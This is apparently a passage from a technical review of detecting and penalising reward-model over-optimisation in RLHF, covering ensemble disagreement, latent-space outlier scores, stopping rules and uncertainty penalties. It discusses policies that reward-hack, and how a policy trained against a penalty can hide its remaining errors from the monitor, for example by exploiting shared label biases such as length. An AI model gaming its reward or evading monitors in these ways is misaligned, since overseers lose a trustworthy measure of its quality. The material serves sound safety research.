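Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B and scored them with an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training problems. They then tested it on GSM8K's test problems, on the harder maths problems in MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct selections at the best n and at n = 512:

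| Dataset | Reward only | Uncertainty only | Reward with uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K at n = 512, the penalty raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's larger figure of 15.5% is a relative gain that compares the penalised method's best accuracy with the reward model's final accuracy. The paper also describes accuracy under the penalty as rising steadily with n, but the table shows a small decline after the peak.

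This is stronger evidence than the InfoRM plots in several respects. The checker provides a gold reward that doesn't share the reward model's errors. The penalty can help only by reordering answers to the same problem, as in the best-of-n tests of disagreement.

The uncertainty score may contain some information about correctness by itself. At n = 1, every method returns the same random answer, so the reward model's best accuracy is at least as high as a random answer's. Choosing by uncertainty alone at n = 512 beat the reward model's best accuracy by 4.8 points on BigBench-Hard. The margins on the two maths datasets, 1.0 and 0.4 points, are too small to mean much.

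The reward model's own features mattered to the result. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to reproduce the output of a random network instead, the best accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for reward-model features in the same experiment. This is further evidence that an ordinary reward model's internal vectors can reveal over-optimisation without a bottleneck. Yu and colleagues also prove that their method beats plain best-of-n in a simplified linear setting, though the proof relies on strong assumptions about the policy, reward model and predictor.

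It is less clear what the score detected. The prompt specified that the final number should follow a special marker. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and it lacked the marker. The uncertainty penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to a preference for familiar formatting.

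If the checker also depends on the marker, removing badly formatted answers would raise measured accuracy even if their reasoning was sound. The reward model's 1.7% on BigBench-Hard makes this more plausible, because many questions there are multiple choice and guessing should score higher. Researchers could test this by accepting correct answers in any format and comparing the uncertainty penalty with a simple penalty for length or a missing marker. They would also have to train a policy against the penalised reward to learn whether the policy could find wrong answers that look familiar.

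### Good outliers and familiar hacks

An outlier score may penalise a policy for improving. If the SFT model gives short, careless answers, a careful answer is unusual, as is a correct solution that the policy finds once in a hundred attempts. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, however, the unflagged responses stayed close to the SFT outputs, and the distance penalty did not make helpful answers worse. This is reasonable evidence for policies that remain fairly similar to their SFT models, but it may not hold for training that changes how a model approaches a task, for example by teaching it to reason at length before answering. Most responses could then become outliers while quality was still rising.

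Other failures may produce hardly any outliers. Suppose one coordinate of a 128-coordinate embedding records only whether an answer is a list, and training raises the share of lists from 8% to 50%, much as it did in the T5 dialogue experiments. If the other coordinates are normally distributed and don't change, MOP at the 1% level rises only from about 1% to about 2%. Comparing average embeddings would easily reveal the change, since with 500 policy outputs and 500 SFT outputs, the two averages on that coordinate would differ by more than 16 standard errors. But a test this sensitive to style would also detect harmless changes.

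Length is a harder case because it can be both a familiar feature and a way to exploit the reward model. Miao and colleagues argue that the bottleneck removes length bias, since policies trained against InfoRM wrote shorter responses on a wide range of datasets. This result supports their claim, but the policies may also have written less because InfoRM changed them less in other ways. A more direct test would be to add padding to fixed answers and measure how InfoRM's scores and distances change.

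A bottleneck also can't correct biased labels. If annotators consistently preferred confident answers regardless of accuracy, a policy could become more confident and raise its reward without producing outliers, as long as it stayed within the range of the SFT outputs. Every reward model trained on those labels might make the same mistake, in which case neither ensemble disagreement nor latent-space distance would reveal it.

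Distance has an advantage once the policy goes beyond that range. A summary six standard deviations longer than average can be an outlier even if every reward model in an ensemble overrates it. But a developer could lose this warning if she removes the part of the distance that comes from proxy reward to make the score more independent, because a policy that exploits a bias in the labels may move its embeddings mainly in the direction that raises reward. If she keeps that part, the score will also rise when the policy improves, so she will need an outside measure of quality to distinguish improvement from over-optimisation.

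## Using the signals during a training run

Most of the work of monitoring a training run comes before the run starts. The developer has to choose which signals to measure, find out how much each one varies when nothing is wrong, and decide what readings will make her intervene.

### Before the run

First, she sets aside a few hundred prompts that the policy won't train on and groups them by type. Harmlessness prompts produced more over-optimisation than helpfulness prompts in the InfoRM experiments, so an average over both could hide a failure in one group.

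She then samples several responses to each prompt from the SFT model. She uses some of them to fit the mean and covariance for the outlier score and to put the ensemble members' scores on a common scale, and keeps the rest to test the signals. She has to use the same temperature and length limit for every later sample, because different sampling settings can change both signals even when the policy hasn't changed. Miao and colleagues used a temperature of 0.8 and a limit of 512 tokens in their 2025 training runs. She also has to keep the reward models that supply the signals frozen.

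The held-back SFT outputs give each signal's normal range. If the outlier test flags 1% of them, the binomial formula predicts that a fresh batch of 500 SFT outputs will contain 12 or more outliers about one time in 200. Disagreement has no such formula, so an engineer can draw many batches of SFT outputs and measure how much the average standard deviation varies between them.

During the run she measures both signals at regular intervals, along with KL divergence, response length and proxy reward. The intervals need to be short because, in the 2024 experiment with a standard reward model, CSI jumped within 100 training steps. Checking every 500 steps could have missed the jump for hundreds of steps.

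### Setting the threshold

The range of readings on SFT outputs covers only sampling noise, but the policy also changes in healthy runs. Coste and colleagues found that ensemble variance nearly tripled even with clean labels, so a threshold based on SFT outputs alone would probably raise an alarm in almost every run. Readings from earlier runs that were healthy according to outside labels are a better guide, especially when the checkpoints compared have similar KL divergence and output length.

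The false-alarm rate that matters is the rate for the whole run. Checking two signals at 20 checkpoints makes 40 tests. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%. Successive checkpoints resemble each other, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 1%. Guaranteeing at most 5% per run would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.125% per test, and it takes thousands of readings from healthy training to find a threshold that they exceed so rarely.

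A developer can avoid this problem by recording the highest reading from each healthy run and setting the alarm at the highest of these. With 19 such runs, a new healthy run of the same kind has a 1 in 20 chance of setting it off. A developer with only two or three earlier runs can't set a meaningful false-alarm rate this way, and should treat an alarm as a reason to read responses rather than stop the run automatically.

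### Rules that stop a run automatically

Miao and colleagues proposed an automatic stopping rule in 2024. At each evaluation, the rule divides the latest change in CSI, ignoring its sign, by the average of all earlier changes, and stops training if the ratio exceeds 10. For example, if the earlier changes averaged 4, a change of more than 40 would end the run.

The rule needs no earlier runs, but it responds only to sudden changes. If CSI rose by 4 at each of 50 evaluations, from 20 to 220, the rule would not trigger a stop. A large jump just below the limit also makes the rule less sensitive. After ten changes averaging 4, a jump of 36 would raise the average to 6.9, and the next change would have to exceed 69 to trigger a stop.

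The rule is too sensitive at the start because the second change is compared with only one earlier change. If CSI were constant apart from normally distributed noise, the rule would have about a 6% chance of stopping the run at that point. Applying the rule only after ten or so evaluations would fix this. The limit of 10 was chosen empirically, and the paper reports no test of the rule.

The 2025 paper tested early stopping based on MOP with Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the SFT model, and the early-stopped policy had a higher win rate than either a policy trained for the full run with the same standard reward model or one trained with a KL penalty. However, Miao and colleagues don't give the MOP level that triggered the stop, and they didn't compare their method with stopping at a fixed step. Any rule that happened to stop training before the late decline would have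 improved on the full run.

In both papers, InfoRM also monitored policies trained against a standard reward model, so those policies were not directly rewarded for changing InfoRM's readings. But a monitor trained on the same preference data as the proxy will tend to learn the same labelling biases.

### Interpreting the two signals together

An alarm from one signal means something different depending on the other.

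| Disagreement | Outliers | What this suggests | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Many | The policy has moved to unfamiliar responses, and the reward models extrapolate differently | A real improvement that takes an unfamiliar form |
| High | Few | Familiar-looking responses exploit some reward models but not others | Mismatched score scales, or a change that the monitor's embedding doesn't represent |
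| Low | Many | The policy has moved to unfamiliar responses, and the reward models all extrapolate in the same way | Either a real improvement or a serious shared error |
| Low | Few | The policy still writes familiar responses, and the reward models agree on their quality | A shared error on familiar-looking responses |

High disagreement with many outliers is the strongest reason to pause training, because that is when the proxy reward is least trustworthy. If disagreement is high but there are few outliers, the developer should first check that the ensemble members' scores are still comparable, then look at which members favour the new responses.

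Low disagreement with many outliers is the hardest combination to interpret. The policy may be writing summaries that are far too long because every reward model has learned to reward length, or it may have learned to check its work. Response length may help, but only judging the quality of the responses can distinguish the two cases.

When both signals are low, the run may be going well, or the policy may be overusing a familiar kind of response, as the T5 policies did with lists. A developer who reads responses only when a signal is high would miss this failure.

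### Responding to an alarm

She should first read the responses with the highest proxy reward, the most disagreement and the largest distances, alongside SFT responses to the same prompts. She also needs a random sample, because the flagged responses don't show how common a fault is. If 5% of responses have a fault, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, though she still has to recognise it.

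If the responses have become worse, she stops the run and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The last checkpoint before the alarm may already produce bad responses, because CSI can stay low while those responses are still scattered. She should therefore have outside judges compare several earlier checkpoints. Restarting from a good checkpoint with the same reward model and settings will probably lead to the same failure. To prevent this, she can strengthen the KL penalty, or collect new comparisons between the faulty responses and better ones and retrain the reward model. Retraining changes the scores and embeddings, so she has to measure the normal ranges again.

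There is only weak evidence that high disagreement is a good guide to which responses to label. Gleave and Irving found that choosing comparisons by variance was no better than choosing them at random. Their comparisons came from a fixed dataset, so the result might be different for responses from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model. It seems sensible to divide the labelling budget between flagged and random responses.

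### What outside labels cost

Afrin and Shihab proved that the same reward-model scores are compatible with very different shared errors, so the developer needs some information about quality from outside the ensemble. An exact checker can provide this cheaply for some mathematics and programming tasks. Most other tasks require human evaluators, and using them to detect small declines in quality is expensive.

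Suppose the policy's responses beat the SFT model's in 60% of comparisons at one checkpoint and 55% at a later one. An 80% chance of detecting that fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1,530 comparisons per checkpoint. If each takes three minutes, that is about 77 hours of work per checkpoint. Tracking 20 checkpoints this way would take more than 30,000 comparisons. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would require only about 390 per checkpoint.

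Judging the two checkpoints directly against each other takes fewer comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 60% and 55% against the SFT model imply that the later checkpoint wins about 45% of comparisons with the earlier one. Distinguishing 45% from an even split takes about 750 comparisons in total, instead of 3,060. This reduction depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption, which can fail if the policy improves in one respect and gets worse in another.

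The signals can reduce the cost of human comparisons by showing when one is most worth making. The researcher should still schedule a few comparisons in advance and make them even if neither signal suggests over-optimisation. Language-model judges are much cheaper than people, but they can make the same errors as the reward models, so she needs to check them against human judgements on the policy's latest responses.

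### Penalising distance in the reward

Instead of waiting for an alarm, a developer can include a signal in the reward, as Coste and colleagues did with disagreement. Miao and colleagues do the same with distance in their information bottleneck latent (IBL) penalty. The policy's reward becomes

r − γD,

where r is the InfoRM score, D is the Mahalanobis distance from the SFT outputs in InfoRM's embedding, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If InfoRM already supplies the reward, the penalty needs little extra computation, because the embedding is available and the mean and covariance of the SFT outputs don't change.

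GPT-4 compared responses from the penalised policy with responses from a policy trained without a penalty against a standard reward model. Across the four base models, the penalised policy won 66% to 81% of comparisons on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts and lost 4% to 8%. On the helpfulness prompts, also from Anthropic, it won 42% to 81% and lost 8% to 20%.

Much of that advantage came from the InfoRM reward model itself, as comparisons with an ensemble make clear. The table gives the percentage of wins minus losses against a policy trained on an ensemble's mean with a variance penalty:

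| Base model | Helpfulness, InfoRM alone | Helpfulness, with IBL | Harmlessness, InfoRM alone | Harmlessness, with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33.1 | 34.4 | 40.5 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 | 19.2 | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1 | 40.5 | 31.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.3 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 45.7 |

The distance penalty added 1 to 13 points to margins that were already large. The same experiments allow an indirect comparison between penalising disagreement and averaging the ensemble's scores. On the two Llama models, InfoRM alone beat both kinds of ensemble by similar margins. On Mistral and Qwen, it beat the variance-penalised ensemble by 7 to 14 points more than it beat the plain mean. In these runs, penalising disagreement seems not to have helped, and on Mistral and Qwen it seems to have made results worse.

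The distance penalty also has a weakness. Suppose the reward head is linear and a rise of one standard deviation in the SFT scores is worth 1 point of reward. For each standard deviation it moves, a response that moves only in the direction that raises its score gains 1 point and loses γ. With γ = 0.1, the value Miao and colleagues recommend, it keeps at least 90% of the gain however far it moves. The penalty mainly discourages movement that doesn't raise the score, so it offers little protection if all the training labels favour length and the policy becomes steadily more verbose. This calculation is only a rough guide to InfoRM's behaviour, because InfoRM's reward head is not linear and its scores may have another scale.

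### Penalising other kinds of uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty with one reward model and no reference set of SFT outputs. Its method, UARM, is designed for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and rewards each one by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the group's average. One overrated response can therefore distort the rewards for the whole group. In the paper's example, a concise, useful answer scores 8 and a wordy one that ignores the instruction to be brief scores 20. The group's average is 9, so GRPO slightly discourages the useful answer (−0.15) and strongly encourages the wordy one (+1.66).

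UARM attaches an interval to each score as follows:

1. The reward model predicts evenly spaced quantiles of the reward, which divide its range into intervals of equal probability. The median serves as the score.
2. On held-out responses with known rewards, UARM counts how many neighbouring intervals it has to join to include the known reward, always joining the narrowest set of a given size.
3. It picks a count that is large enough for most of these responses. For 90% coverage with 999 responses, that is the 900th smallest count.
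4. For a new response, it joins that many intervals and uses the width of the result as its measure of uncertainty.

During training, responses with wide intervals have less influence on the policy. Pan and colleagues report better-calibrated reward models, less reward hacking and better responses on three preference datasets.

The coverage guarantee in this procedure comes from conformal prediction, a method for turning past errors into prediction intervals. The guarantee holds only if new responses are statistically interchangeable with the held-out ones. Optimisation breaks that condition by making overrated responses more common, which weakens the guarantee at the point where the developer most needs it. The intervals are also designed to cover the rewards in the data, so if raters consistently overrated padded answers, a narrow interval around an inflated score would count as accurate.

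Hahami and colleagues give a general formula for a cautious reward that includes the usual ensemble rules as special cases. Reversing the signs gives a version in which uncertainty raises the reward instead of lowering it. Both versions are mathematically possible, and they choose the cautious one because they want to prevent reward hacking.

Even a very cautious setting doesn't correct a shared error. All five members overrated response C in the earlier example, and with β = 0.01 the formula lowers its reward only from 2.28 to 2.21. That is still higher than the 0.92 that the decent response A gets.

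Hahami and colleagues also estimate that a variance computed from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%. If the variance is part of the reward, the policy can learn to favour responses on which those five models happen to agree.

### How a signal loses its value as a check

Once a signal affects the reward, optimisation favours responses with good readings as well as high scores. A simple calculation shows how misleading the readings can become. Suppose 64 candidate responses have gold rewards and scoring errors that are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Proxy reward is the sum of the two. A detector measures the scoring error, but with independent noise of the same variance. The best candidate then has these expected values:

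| Selection by | Gold reward | Proxy–gold gap | Detector reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Proxy reward minus half the detector reading | 1.91 | 0.96 | 0 |

The penalty improves the selected response, but more than half of the gap remains and the detector's average reading is exactly normal. The weight of one half gives the highest gold reward, so in this model, a developer who tunes the penalty as well as possible also removes any sign of the remaining error from the average reading.

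Real policies and detectors are more complicated, and the IBL experiments don't directly show how much value a signal loses after a policy has trained against it. Miao and colleagues don't report how accurately MOP identifies bad responses after training against the distance. To save money, they also used outliers in InfoRM's embedding to compare several methods for preventing reward hacking. That comparison is biased towards IBL, which penalises distance in the same embedding. GPT-4's judgements are more informative because the policy did not train on them.

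Choosing settings by a signal causes a milder version of the same problem. Miao and colleagues found that MOP was elevated when γ was below 0.1 and low when it was 0.1 or above. But MOP can't show when γ is too high, because a policy that never changed would also have low MOP. They chose the smallest value that kept MOP low, and win rates judged by GPT-4 also favoured it.

A developer who wants both a penalty and a monitor should keep one signal out of the reward. She could penalise distance in one reward model's embedding and monitor disagreement among separately pretrained reward models. Disagreement among linear heads on the penalised embedding would be a poor monitor, because it is nearly the same quantity as the distance.
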